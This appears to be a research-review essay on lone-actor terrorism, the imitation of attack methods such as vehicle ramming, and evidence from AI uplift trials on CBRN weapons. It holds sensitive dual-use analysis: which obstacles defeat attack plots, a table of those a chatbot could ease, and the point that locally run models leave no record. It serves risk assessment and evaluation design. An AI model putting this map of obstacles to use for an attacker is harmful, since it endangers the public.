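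More than half of the offenders in McBride and colleagues' study hurt nobody. The quarter of offenders with the weakest ties to extremist groups and people killed an average of 1.7 people each, compared with 0.35 for the quarter with the strongest ties. Counting both deaths and injuries, the averages were 15.4 and 0.74.

Much of that gap comes from the gunman who killed 60 people in Las Vegas in 2017 and whose attack accounts for 927 of the dead and injured. Without him, the averages for the least connected quarter drop to about one death and four casualties. Those averages are still the highest of the four quarters, and the team relied on statistical tests that a single extreme case cannot dominate. But among attacks that hurt someone, the team found no significant difference in deaths between the quarters. The strongly connected offenders included many environmental and animal-rights extremists,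 who mostly attacked property. Loners therefore seem deadlier in large part because they more often attacked people.

Guns may explain much of the difference between America and Europe. McBride and colleagues cite an estimate by the political scientist Brian Phillips that a lone actor's attack in the United States kills 124 percent more people than a group's. Schuurman and colleagues suggest that easy access to firearms may be the reason. A group can make up for a weak weapon with training, planning and numbers. A lone attacker gains more from a weapon that needs none of these, and where such weapons are common, he loses little destructive power by acting alone. An attacker's low skill therefore doesn't imply that he will do little harm, and threat models need to account for this.

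### Lone actors and CBRN weapons

Hardly any lone attackers use the weapons that developers worry about most. In *An Army of One*, Ackerman and Pinson (2014) used two datasets of attempts to acquire or use CBRN weapons to compare lone actors and small independent cells with formal terrorist organisations. The individuals and cells had plotted less often, on a smaller scale and with cruder methods. They also seem to have limited their ambitions to what they could manage, as lone actors do with other weapons. However, their attacks tended to get better media coverage than those of organisations. A CBRN weapon that is hard to obtain can therefore still be effective, even if it injures few people.

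*CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* summarises Pinson's presentation of data from START, a terrorism research consortium led by the University of Maryland. Lone actors and autonomous cells accounted for 14 percent of the 458 events between 1990 and 2011. Fifty-one percent of their events became actual attacks, compared with 42 percent for formal organisations. Only they carried out radiological attacks, and none of them used a nuclear weapon.

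The 51 percent figure is not good evidence that lone actors are more competent. They account for only about 64 of the 458 events (14 percent), so a gap of nine points could easily be chance. Lone plotters also tend to attempt simpler attacks. And their abandoned plans may leave no record, while a group's may come out through an informant or a captured document. If many such plans are missing, the true share of lone plots that became attacks would be well below 51 percent.

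*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) reports START's updated figures on 593 ideologically motivated events from 1990 to 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Individuals account for 14.2 percent of the events, small cells for 7.8 percent and formal groups for 64.4 percent, with the rest unknown. Individuals and cells together make up a larger share than in the earlier data, but START also added older cases, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that lone actors have become more interested. The number of events per year has declined since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten.

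Most of the 284 attacks and attempts involved chemicals. Only 28 were biological, and every biological one since 2011 has used a toxin rather than an infectious organism. Across all countries and kinds of attacker, CBRN effects killed at least 546 people over the 35 years, and at least 43 percent of the attacks took place amid an active insurgency. Binder concludes that people who pursue these weapons generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. He found that sophisticated work with biological agents is extremely rare, and that the only people who have managed it were criminals with inside access.

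Those findings support the critics of current threat models, but the abandoned plots give the developers a better argument. START knows of 32 cases in which plotters gave up on a CBRN weapon, and in 12 of them a conventional plot followed. This is the most direct evidence of the filter in any of these datasets, although the 12 include groups as well as individuals. Binder considers it possible but unproven that many successful conventional attackers had first looked into CBRN weapons and dropped the idea. If he is right, more people want such weapons than the attack record shows, and a capable AI model might help some of them.

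START has also built a database of the people involved, which lists 541 people going back to 1932. Some had ideological motives and others had criminal ones, such as revenge or money. More than a third of the entries are for people active in the United States, probably because American courts publish more. Education is known for only 148 people. About seven in ten of them had at least some university education, which is roughly the background that Anthropic and OpenAI assume for their novice. But the figure includes members of organisations, and reporters may be more likely to mention a degree than the lack of one.

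Individuals acting alone made up 184 of the 541. Of these, 136 were criminals, and only a few dozen had a known or suspected ideological motive. Twelve individuals each killed at least five people, 203 in total. Binder classes all twelve as criminally motivated, so none would appear in a dataset of lone-actor terrorists. Only one is known to have had an advanced education. Lone attackers have therefore killed many people with CBRN materials without needing the expertise that developers treat as the main barrier.

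## How attack methods spread by imitation

An attacker can judge whether a weapon is reliable, simple or destructive from what happened when someone else used it, so he can choose largely by copying. Usually, someone shows that a method works, news coverage or propaganda spreads it to strangers, and a few of them copy it.

Miller and Hayward (2019), in *'I did my bit'*, argue that attacks in which someone drives a vehicle into people come in waves. They wanted to know why these attacks became common only after 2014, even though cars and trucks had been everywhere for decades. Harmless crazes spread in much the same way. Seventeen million people took part in the ice bucket challenge of 2014, and interest faded soon afterwards.

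This explanation draws on Gabriel Tarde, a late nineteenth-century French social theorist. He thought people absorb ideas and habits from one another, often without noticing, and then reject, repeat or adapt them. Newspapers and the telegraph let this happen among people who never met. On this view, a method can spread without the cause it first served, which would explain why people with opposed politics, or none, have used vehicles as weapons in the same way.

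### The spread of vehicle attacks

Nobody can say with confidence who carried out the first vehicle-ramming attack. *Update on Vehicle Rammings* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2025) traces the method to 1964. *Violent Extremist Innovation* (Argentino, Maher and Winter, 2021) dates its first use by Sunni Islamist terrorists to 2008, when Palestinian militants carried out three such attacks on Israeli civilians. Miller and Hayward cite examples by both Palestinians and Israeli settlers from as early as 2001. None of these early attacks led to a worldwide wave of similar attacks.

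In 2010 al-Qaeda's branch in the Arabian Peninsula promoted driving vehicles into crowds in its English-language magazine. According to Argentino and colleagues, the article produced no immediate response anywhere. Miller and Hayward suspect that the magazine took the idea from a lone attacker who drove into a crowd at the University of North Carolina in 2006, injuring nine people.

To see when the method took off, Miller and Hayward collected 125 attacks from 1999 to 2017 from two terrorism databases and news reports, including attacks by people with no political motive. The attacks were sporadic until 2014. A first wave in Israel and the West Bank then peaked in 2015, and a second followed in Europe and North America. In 2017 they counted 32 attacks in Western cities and 10 in Jerusalem and the West Bank.

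The Nice attack of July 2016 came early in the second wave. Argentino and colleagues call it a proof of concept, because it showed how many people such a crude method could kill. Vehicles caused 99 terrorism deaths in Western countries that year, just over half of the total, and most of them were in Nice.

Miller and Hayward argue that two common explanations, propaganda and tighter security, don't account for the timing of the wave. More than four years passed between the al-Qaeda article and the first high-profile attacks in Western cities, and Islamic State's magazine articles on the subject appeared only after Nice. Better security at airports and public buildings is said to have pushed terrorists towards easier targets, but it had been building up since the 1970s, so it can't explain a sudden rise four decades later.

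The dates are good evidence that the magazines didn't trigger the wave. They are weaker evidence that the magazines had no effect, since a reader might have come across the idea in 2010 and taken it seriously only after the Nice attack.

A cluster of attacks doesn't prove imitation, because a shared grievance can lead many people to attack around the same time. Miller and Hayward cite a study by Perry, Hasisi and Perry of 62 vehicle attacks by lone attackers in Israel and the West Bank between 2000 and early 2016. No terrorist organisation carried out any of them, and only 14.5 percent of the attackers had engaged in terrorism before. Over half declared a nationalist or religious motive, so rising political tension could explain part of the wave without any imitation.

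Individual cases give more direct evidence. In June 2017 a man with no known interest in extremism drove a van into worshippers outside a London mosque. He said it was revenge for the London Bridge attack, which had also begun with a van. In 2018 a man killed ten people with a van in Toronto. He said he was inspired by a Californian who had shot people and hit others with his car in 2014, and he hoped others would follow his own example. Toronto and Nice were both vehicle attacks of the same period, but the model the Toronto attacker acknowledged came from his own subculture of men angry at women.

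Jenkins and Butterworth's database holds 324 vehicle attacks. The 27 from the nine months to July 2025 killed 76 people. They find that attacks still come in clusters and are gradually becoming more frequent in richer countries, but they see no sustained surge. This goes against the first half of a forecast by Miller and Hayward, who expected vehicle attacks to become less prominent and another method to spread in their place, according to the University of Kent's *Rise in vehicle attacks a ‘social virus’ spread by media networks*.

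Airline hijackings increased much faster than vehicle attacks. Jenkins and Butterworth count 28 hijackings worldwide in 1968 and 84 in 1969. They suggest that the risk to the attacker explains the difference. More than a quarter of vehicle attackers have died in their attacks, whereas no hijacker died in 1968 or 1969. About 18 percent of hijackers died in 1972, and hijackings then fell steeply as airports also began to screen passengers. The explanation is plausible for hijackers who wanted asylum or a ransom, but less convincing for vehicle attackers, some of whom were trying to get themselves killed.

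The size of a wave also depends on what researchers count. Jenkins and Butterworth leave out the many drivers who hit protesters in the United States in the summer of 2020, because most seem to have wanted to frighten people rather than kill them. They examined 52 such incidents and judged 19 clearly malicious. Adding just those 19 would give 2020 its own large cluster.

### The Pittsburgh attack and its imitators

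Attackers' own words can be better evidence of copying than dates and counts, because they can show whom the attackers had in mind. On 27 October 2018, a gunman killed eleven people at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh. In *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026) looked for references to him in what later attackers wrote, posted and marked on their weapons. They describe seven people who mentioned him or a slogan from his last online post.

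| Later attack | Target | Trace of the Pittsburgh gunman |
|---|---|---|
| Christchurch, March 2019 | Two mosques | Slogan in the name of a profile picture |
| Poway, April 2019 | Synagogue | Five mentions in a manifesto |
| Buffalo, May 2022 | Supermarket with many Black customers | Name in writings and on a weapon |
| Bratislava, October 2022 | LGBT bar | Name in a list of role models |
| Jacksonville, August 2023 | Shop | Probable reference to the slogan on a weapon |
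| Nashville, January 2025 | School | Three mentions in an online log |
| Minneapolis, August 2025 | School | Name and slogan on a weapon |

Amman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of imitation that people often confuse. Contagion is a rise in attacks after a heavily publicised one, usually lasting about two weeks. A copycat effect lasts months or years, and the imitators copy the person as well as the act. All seven attacks in the table fall outside the two-week window, so a study of contagion alone would have missed them.

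Online communities help keep such memories alive. At the team's request, the German monitoring organisation CEMAS searched nearly two million messages from Terrorgram, a loose Telegram network that encourages lone attacks. The gunman's name appeared in 116 original messages, and users forwarded messages containing it 420 times. Mentions rose around the anniversary every October from 2019 to 2024. They made up a small share of the collection, but people were still commemorating him six years later.

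The study is good evidence that attackers copy presentation. Amman and colleagues also conclude, with less evidence, that lone attackers take tactical lessons from their predecessors. Their clearest example is the Pittsburgh gunman himself, who had studied earlier attackers and tried to avoid their mistakes. Most of the seven borrowed a name or a slogan, but only one attacked a synagogue. Some also named other killers, so it is impossible to tell how much any one killer mattered. A search that begins with a famous attacker will also find the people who mention him but miss those who copied him without saying so and those whom his fate deterred.

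### Who comes up with new methods

Researchers disagree about who tends to introduce new attack methods. Jeffrey Simon, who wrote the 2013 book *Lone Wolf Terrorism*, argues that people acting alone are unusually inventive. On UCLA's news site, he reasons that a loner has no group to stifle his ideas and no supporters to alienate. He credits lone attackers with the first vehicle bombing (1920), major midair bombing of an aircraft (1955), hijacking (1961) and product tampering (1982), as well as the anthrax letters of 2001. TIME carried the same argument but described these as firsts in the United States, so some may have followed earlier examples abroad.

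Five cases in eighty years are weak evidence for a general claim, and Simon picked them because they were striking. Wilson, in *Book Review*, notes that Simon calls his book a selective look at some of the more notable loners. No court convicted anyone of the attacks of 1920, 1982 or 2001, so it is partly a guess that one person was behind each. The suspect in the 2001 anthrax case, according to a review in Lawfare, was a microbiologist who worked in biodefence, and few lone attackers have similar skills.

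Argentino and colleagues come close to the opposite conclusion. They studied two innovations, vehicles and drones, among jihadists and the violent far right. In both cases, they write, militants first used the innovation in war zones or fragile states, where they had room to train and experiment. The Lebanese group Hezbollah flew a drone over Israel in 2005. Islamic State later devoted a research unit and a lot of money to developing battlefield drones. As of 2021, no jihadist had used a drone in a terrorist attack outside a war zone.

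The vehicle case supports Argentino and colleagues less well. Organisations developed vehicle bombs, starting with attacks in Beirut in 1981 and 1983, and the more elaborate versions required expertise and money. But driving into a crowd requires neither, and individuals did much to spread that method. Argentino and colleagues themselves attribute its popularity more to the man who attacked Nice than to instructions from al-Qaeda or Islamic State. So organisations seem to have an advantage when a new method takes money and testing, and little or none when it doesn't, though two case studies can't establish this as a rule.

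Most terrorist groups innovate little, according to CSIS. A failed experiment wastes money and embarrasses the group, and testing exposes it to surveillance. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Even the September 11 attackers combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide attack. *Terrorist Innovation* (2016) likewise describes most of what terrorists do as emulation and gradual adaptation. But terrorists do have an incentive to try something new. Lawfare's *Drivers of Terrorist Innovation* points out that defences focus on familiar tactics, so an unfamiliar one can be very effective when it works.

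The reasons CSIS gives for this caution apply only partly to someone acting alone. He has no organisation to embarrass, which supports Simon's case. But he also has no colleagues to test an idea with and no reserves to absorb a failure, and he may get only one attempt. Simon's argument is mainly about malevolent creativity and gives little reason to expect loners to be better at carrying out an idea.

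### How researchers measure novelty

The lack of an agreed definition of a new attack makes the dispute harder to settle. Amman and colleagues applied a threat-assessment checklist to the Pittsburgh case and marked the item for creativity and innovation as present, partly because the attack was the deadliest on Jews in American history. By that standard, an attack that uses a very ordinary method can count as innovative if it kills enough people.

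Logan, Ligon and Derrick (2019), in *Measuring Tactical Innovation in Terrorist Attacks*, separated these qualities. They applied ideas from creativity research to a sample of terrorist attacks and looked for features that tended to occur together. They found three dimensions: novelty, relevance and elegance. In creativity research, relevance means roughly that something does its intended job, and elegance means that its parts fit together well. A paper umbrella would score high on novelty and low on relevance.

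Novelty in their data had more to do with the weapon and how attackers used it than with whom they attacked. The more novel attacks were more likely to involve explosives, which usually take expertise and coordination. Lone attackers often lack both, so organisations will tend to score higher on novelty. A conference paper, *Cultural Potency and Unique Proficiency*, coded 3,569 attacks by extremist organisations for similar qualities and found two main dimensions instead of three, so the number of dimensions may depend on the data and the coding.

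*Constraints to malevolent innovation in terrorist attacks* (2021) conflicts with Simon's view that the absence of constraints explains inventiveness. This two-part study, which also used a large set of coded attacks, found that internal constraints prompted attackers to use novel tactics. Both internal and external constraints could also make attacks fail. If a shortage of money, skill or helpers counts as an internal constraint, lone attackers have many such constraints. They might then improvise more than groups do, out of need, and fail more often.

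*Predicting Novel Terrorism* (Lampe, Herschinger and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler rule. It classifies each attack by weapon, attack type, target type and country, and counts an attack as novel if no earlier attack in more than thirty years of records has the same combination. None of the four has to be new. A computer can apply this rule to tens of thousands of attacks without a coder having to decide whether each one seems creative.

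Lampe and colleagues began with 93,110 attacks from 2005 to 2016. They could link 42,252 of them to one of 1,121 named perpetrators, and they matched these with about 2.2 million newspaper articles. Novel attacks caused more casualties than others. The content of news coverage about an organisation was also related to how soon it would attack again and whether the next attack would be novel. They think the coverage causes attacks to a very limited extent, if at all, and treat it as a cheap source of warning signs.

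Because the rule includes the country, it counts some copying as novelty. An attacker who brings a well-known method to a country where nobody has used it against that kind of target counts as an innovator. This standard makes sense for a government, whose police may be unprepared for the method, but it can't identify the method's inventor. The rule also misses invention within a category, since two very different uses of a vehicle against the same kind of target could get the same four labels.

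Little can be inferred about lone actors from these results, because the study is about organisations and excludes more than half of the attacks, which have no known perpetrator. One perpetrator alone accounts for 6,490 attacks, so a few very active groups strongly influence the results. All of these measures are also based on attacks that took place, whereas laboratory tests of creativity are based on ideas.

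### What this means for chatbots

If most attackers copy earlier attacks, a chatbot could make copying easier. It could gather scattered accounts of an attack, translate them and adapt them to one user's situation. CSIS expects AI to help in roughly this way, since it can organise and personalise information that is mostly public already. It would help most with methods that people have seen succeed but can't reproduce.

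A chatbot might also remove the need for a visible example by persuading someone that an untried method would work. The idea of vehicle attacks was in print from 2010, but it became popular only after attackers had shown what it could do. The al-Qaeda article is a reason to doubt that chatbots would often have this effect, because it too recommended a method to willing readers and got almost no response. But a chatbot, unlike a magazine, can respond to a reader's doubts.

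Existing uplift trials could detect whether AI makes an attack method easier to copy, at least for the weapons they cover. They would miss this kind of persuasion, because participants don't choose the method. OpenAI's October rules on past massacres address copying, but they can't affect what an attacker sees in the news.

Imitation also changes how much harm a developer should attribute to a single attack that its chatbot assisted. If the chatbot helps one person carry out a conspicuous attack by a method that others can easily repeat, his imitators would learn of it from the news and might never use a chatbot. An estimate that counts only the harm done by the chatbot's users would exclude the harm from these imitators.

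## Why ambitious plots fail, and whether AI removes the obstacles

An attack method can spread by imitation only among people able to carry it out. Anyone who can drive can copy a vehicle attack, but copying a chemical attack takes knowledge of chemistry that news reports don't teach. Most plots that require technical work stall or fall short, and how much AI could change that depends on what stopped them.

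Gupta and colleagues counted how far earlier CBRN plots had got in order to judge how reliable a dangerous plan would need to be. Their figures come from START's incident database, which covers groups as well as individuals, and exclude plans too vague to show real intent.

| Type of weapon | Plots | Plots that led to use | Attacks with 100 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 (55%) | 11 (3%) |
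| Biological | 89 | 23 (26%) | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 (7%) | 0 |

Most biological plotters failed before using anything. More than half of the chemical plotters carried out an attack, but few of those attacks hurt many people. Some plotters presumably wanted to harm only one person, so 3 percent understates the success rate of those trying to kill a crowd.

### What gets in the way

Researchers often blame the failure of ambitious plots on a lack of tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes three kinds. Somatic knowledge is physical skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't, such as a mechanic's sense that a certain rattle is harmless. Communal knowledge is divided among the members of a team,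 as in a restaurant kitchen, so a lone actor has to do without it.

Michael Kenney, who studies how militants learn, considers practical experience far more valuable than abstract technical knowledge. He thinks this leads militant groups to prioritize learning by doing, as Broekaert and Clarke report in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*. Broekaert and Clarke also report that Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse and killed fewer people towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers were dead. Any written instructions the group still had were evidently not enough to make up for their loss.

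Learning by doing requires feedback. A piano student hears a wrong note at once, but someone who builds a weapon in secret may not find out whether it works until he uses it, and he can't ask a competent person to check it. He can also injure himself while practising, and neighbours or police may notice his purchases and odd hours. Islamic State could test its weapons on a battlefield and try again, but a lone attacker in a peaceful city usually can't.

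He also has to obtain materials and keep working for months without encouragement. Few of the lone attackers Schuurman and colleagues studied seem to have prepared on that scale. A personal crisis may help turn someone towards violence, but it would also make long, careful work harder.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, puts more weight on organisation. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares the large American and Soviet programmes with smaller secret ones in Iraq and South Africa. Results depended heavily on whether managers kept teams together and let them share what they knew, and secrecy made both harder. In one Soviet case, staff at a new site received written instructions from colleagues elsewhere but still needed years, and some of those colleagues' help, to reproduce the work.

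### Aum Shinrikyo

Ouagrham-Gormley also examined Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that is the usual test case for whether money and training are enough. In the early 1990s it had great wealth, its own companies and members with science degrees, and its leaders wanted to kill on a large scale. Members attempted several biological attacks but are not known to have killed anyone that way. The chemical programme got further, and members released a nerve agent in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than twenty people in total and injuring thousands.

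Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members of Aum Shinrikyo for a 2011 Center for a New American Security study and traced many of the group's problems to how it worked. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, could start and fund a project on his own authority, but the same hierarchy distorted how his followers developed the weapons and judged their progress. The work stayed within a small circle of trusted members. Accidents kept happening, and the leaders rushed the subway attack because they expected a police raid.

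The Aum case is limited evidence about lone actors. Someone working alone would not have to please a guru, which was part of what held Aum back, but he would also lack its money and staff. And Aum's chemists did make something lethal. The case is better evidence that a science degree doesn't make someone competent at an unfamiliar job done in secret. Developers who define their assumed attacker by his education should take that into account.

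### What a chatbot could supply

According to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, the most immediate danger from AI in biology will probably be lower barriers for inexperienced people. In its assessment, AI can help them search the literature, reason through procedures and troubleshoot, and can replace some know-how that used to take decades to acquire. These obstacles are informational, and a plot also faces other kinds.

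| Obstacle | What a chatbot could plausibly do about it |
|---|---|
| Finding and understanding information | A great deal |
| Diagnosing errors | Some, if the user can describe the problem and recognise a bad answer |
| Skill with the hands | A little, since the user still has to practise |
| Patience | Some, by getting a beginner past discouraging early steps |
| Materials and equipment | Very little, beyond explaining what a task requires |
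| Nerve | Nothing by way of technical help, though a chatbot might encourage someone |
| Secrecy | Mixed, since the user asks fewer people but leaves a record with the company |

Someone who runs a downloaded model on his own computer leaves no such record. Zhang explains that once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), the developer can't withdraw the model or monitor its use. Zhang cites estimates that downloadable models lag six months to a year behind the best closed ones. In August 2025, OpenAI found that its downloadable model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of its leading closed models on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology.

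Automation could make manual skill less of an obstacle. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments. People still built the laboratory, stocked it and dealt with some breakdowns, and its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules. Someone requesting an experiment needs less skill, but needs the owners' permission to use the laboratory.

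### Trials at a desk

Uplift trials test how much of this help people can use, and the early ones found little. In a RAND study reviewed by Gupta and colleagues, 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with 2023 models and some without. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were (p = 0.64). OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most mild uplift, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

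Later models did better. In a 2025 Anthropic trial with eight to ten people in each group, Claude Opus 4 gave an uplift of 2.53 times and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 gave 1.70 times. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices who had models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four problem sets that had expert scores, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet.

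*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post about the study, points out that accuracy rose from about 5 percent to 17 percent, so the novices still got most answers wrong. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. The uplift could therefore grow as people learn to use AI, even if the models stay the same.

Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 527 participants across the four CBRN domains. Participants played a lone actor with $7,500 in three of the domains and a smuggler with $75,000 in the nuclear scenario. One group planned for a day with a search engine, and another used an unreleased Amazon model. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plans with it on the second. Specialists scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. The team counted an improvement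 as material only if it was statistically significant and was at least a tenth of the scoring scale.

Only the radiological plans met that standard, and biology showed the least uplift. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and the model's scores fell below the thresholds in a repeat test. The chemical results show that a model can explain well without providing uplift. Specialists rated the model's teaching as equal to an expert's or better in 69 percent of the chemical plans, but the scientific quality of those plans was no better than that of plans people made with a search engine.

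The specialists also disagreed about what would stop an attacker. The science experts gave the AI-assisted biological plans a 7 percent chance, on average, of delivering a weapon, while experts on terrorist operations gave them 25 percent. If both panels are right about their own fields, the science was still the harder part. All of these figures are opinions, because nobody carried out any of the plans.

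### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Plans can't show whether a beginner has the manual skill to follow them. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave five beginners an AI model and five only the internet. The AI group tended to do better, but ten people are too few to show much. The team concluded that such studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do rather than aim for a statistical conclusion. This is reasonable for a pilot study, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs some idea of how large the effect is.

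Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much AI helps novices in biology in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Working at the research organisation Active Site, they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates and half from biological fields. These participants were close to the novices OpenAI and Anthropic describe in their thresholds. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

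Each participant worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions for reaching them. The five tasks simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
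|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| A typical task of this kind, estimated from all the data | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. The typical-task estimate comes from a statistical model the team chose after seeing how few people had succeeded. Under that model, there is about an 86 percent chance that AI helped, and an effect larger than 2.6-fold is unlikely. The people with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, and grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

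Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would finish the core tasks. Few participants did, which made the trial much less sensitive than its designers had intended. Even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with these success rates would have detected the effect only about 36 percent of the time. The findings are consistent with AI giving no benefit, a modest benefit or a modest handicap, but not with the idea that mid-2025 chatbots turned most beginners into competent virologists.

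Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI chatbots came to think the tools had helped them less, while those without them became more convinced that they would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which makes sense if manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Participants who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells.

The trial also gives a rough measure of patience. Although the participants were paid and ran no risk of arrest, 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions. In the AI group, 17 of 77 never requested any materials for the DNA task. A real attacker might be more determined than these students, but might also be much less stable.

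### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Some commentators took the results as proof that tacit knowledge still protects the public. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and reached a different view. They focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right components and method before doing any work by hand. A chatbot should be able to solve that problem.

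Hong and colleagues recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials asked for the right ones, though many of the 56 also asked for alternatives. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right components and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task.

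That estimate is probably somewhat high, since people who chose correctly may have been more careful overall. The other 17 made the right choices and still failed, so good advice wasn't enough for most of them. But the chatbots' mistakes explain much of what had looked like a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

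Jia and colleagues argue that basic laboratory skill was never much of a barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They point to the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and to the thousands of students who enter a yearly engineering biology competition. Most of those people had teachers, but a lone attacker wouldn't. The Active Site trial is better evidence, because more than half of the participants who had only the internet to learn from taught themselves to grow cells.

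*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article on a Georgetown University site, takes the opposite view, arguing that assessments of AI give too much weight to knowledge that people can write down, and too little to tacit knowledge and the work of joining the stages of a weapons programme. The dispute depends largely on what a dangerous result requires. Jia and colleagues hold that the simplest route to misuse takes only foundational skills. If they are right, an attacker wouldn't need the expert judgement that takes years to develop. The Active Site trial can't settle this because participants did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into a single project.

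### What the trials leave open

Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, so its trial did not measure how hard they are to acquire. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that such limits are normal, based on interviews with 16 people who run uplift trials. Researchers have to limit a trial to a narrow path to harm, and AI that gives no uplift on that path may still give uplift on another.

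Researchers also can't recruit terrorists for these trials, so they use students or professionals, who have different motives and take different risks. The participants know whether they have AI, and their expectations may affect how hard they try. One interviewee expected a complete novice to get little from a chatbot at first, and perhaps much more after six months of practice. Developers want to know how well people will use AI in the years after a release, but a trial measures only how well they use it today.

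The comparison group is also becoming harder to define. For the internet group, Active Site blocked every AI tool it knew of, including search engines' AI summaries, but four of the 76 people still admitted to occasional AI use. Comparison with such a group measures what AI as a whole adds, but not what a new model adds beyond last year's.

Models can also change during a trial. Companies sometimes alter a model without announcing it, and one interviewee saw a model start refusing requests it had previously accepted. Active Site gave its participants newer models as they came out, so its trial tested a changing set of tools. One of the trial's designers counted four new leading models launched while it ran (METR, 2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The designer proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use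 for each release.

The participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the last weeks of the study. Models have since improved a great deal. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and significantly help a malicious user. Anthropic later judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

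Those judgements concern what the models can do, and a beginner's results depend only partly on that. The 2025 models also beat most specialists on written tests, yet the Active Site participants still struggled. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work. Until someone runs those studies, the best laboratory evidence is about chatbots well over a year old.

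### The argument from past failure

Technical plots have nearly always failed, and people who doubt the danger often infer that they will go on failing. That inference holds only while whatever caused the failures remains in place.

The argument that AI leaves these obstacles in place is fairly strong when they are physical. Gupta and colleagues cite 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of the most dangerous nuclear materials, and the material was recovered in 19 of them. A chatbot would do little to change that. The argument is weaker for chemical and biological plots, because Binder found that plotters generally lacked the relevant skills, and AI companies are trying to make expertise widely available.

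Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, challenge the argument by describing how Breivik carried out complex chemical work alone before his Oslo attack. His case shows that a determined loner can sometimes overcome a lack of training. But his was the only bomb in the European data on lone actors that killed anyone, so the case doesn't show that many could do the same, and skill in chemistry may not carry over to biology.

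If AI supplies the expertise, more plots can succeed even if the other obstacles remain, as some sceptics argue they will. Suppose that one plotter in ten can master the science, one in ten of those can get the materials, and one in ten of those can finish the job undetected. One in a thousand succeeds. If a chatbot lets five in ten master the science, five in a thousand succeed. That is still few, but five times as many as before.

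This calculation assumes that people who need the chatbot's help are as likely as anyone else to get past the later obstacles, which is doubtful. Someone who could never have learned the science alone may also be careless with suppliers or quick to give up, and then the increase would be smaller than fivefold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to imagine that a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. Given that result, they judged a human-caused outbreak twice as likely. That increase is large but well short of fivefold, perhaps partly because such outbreaks can also come from laboratory accidents or from people who already have the skills.

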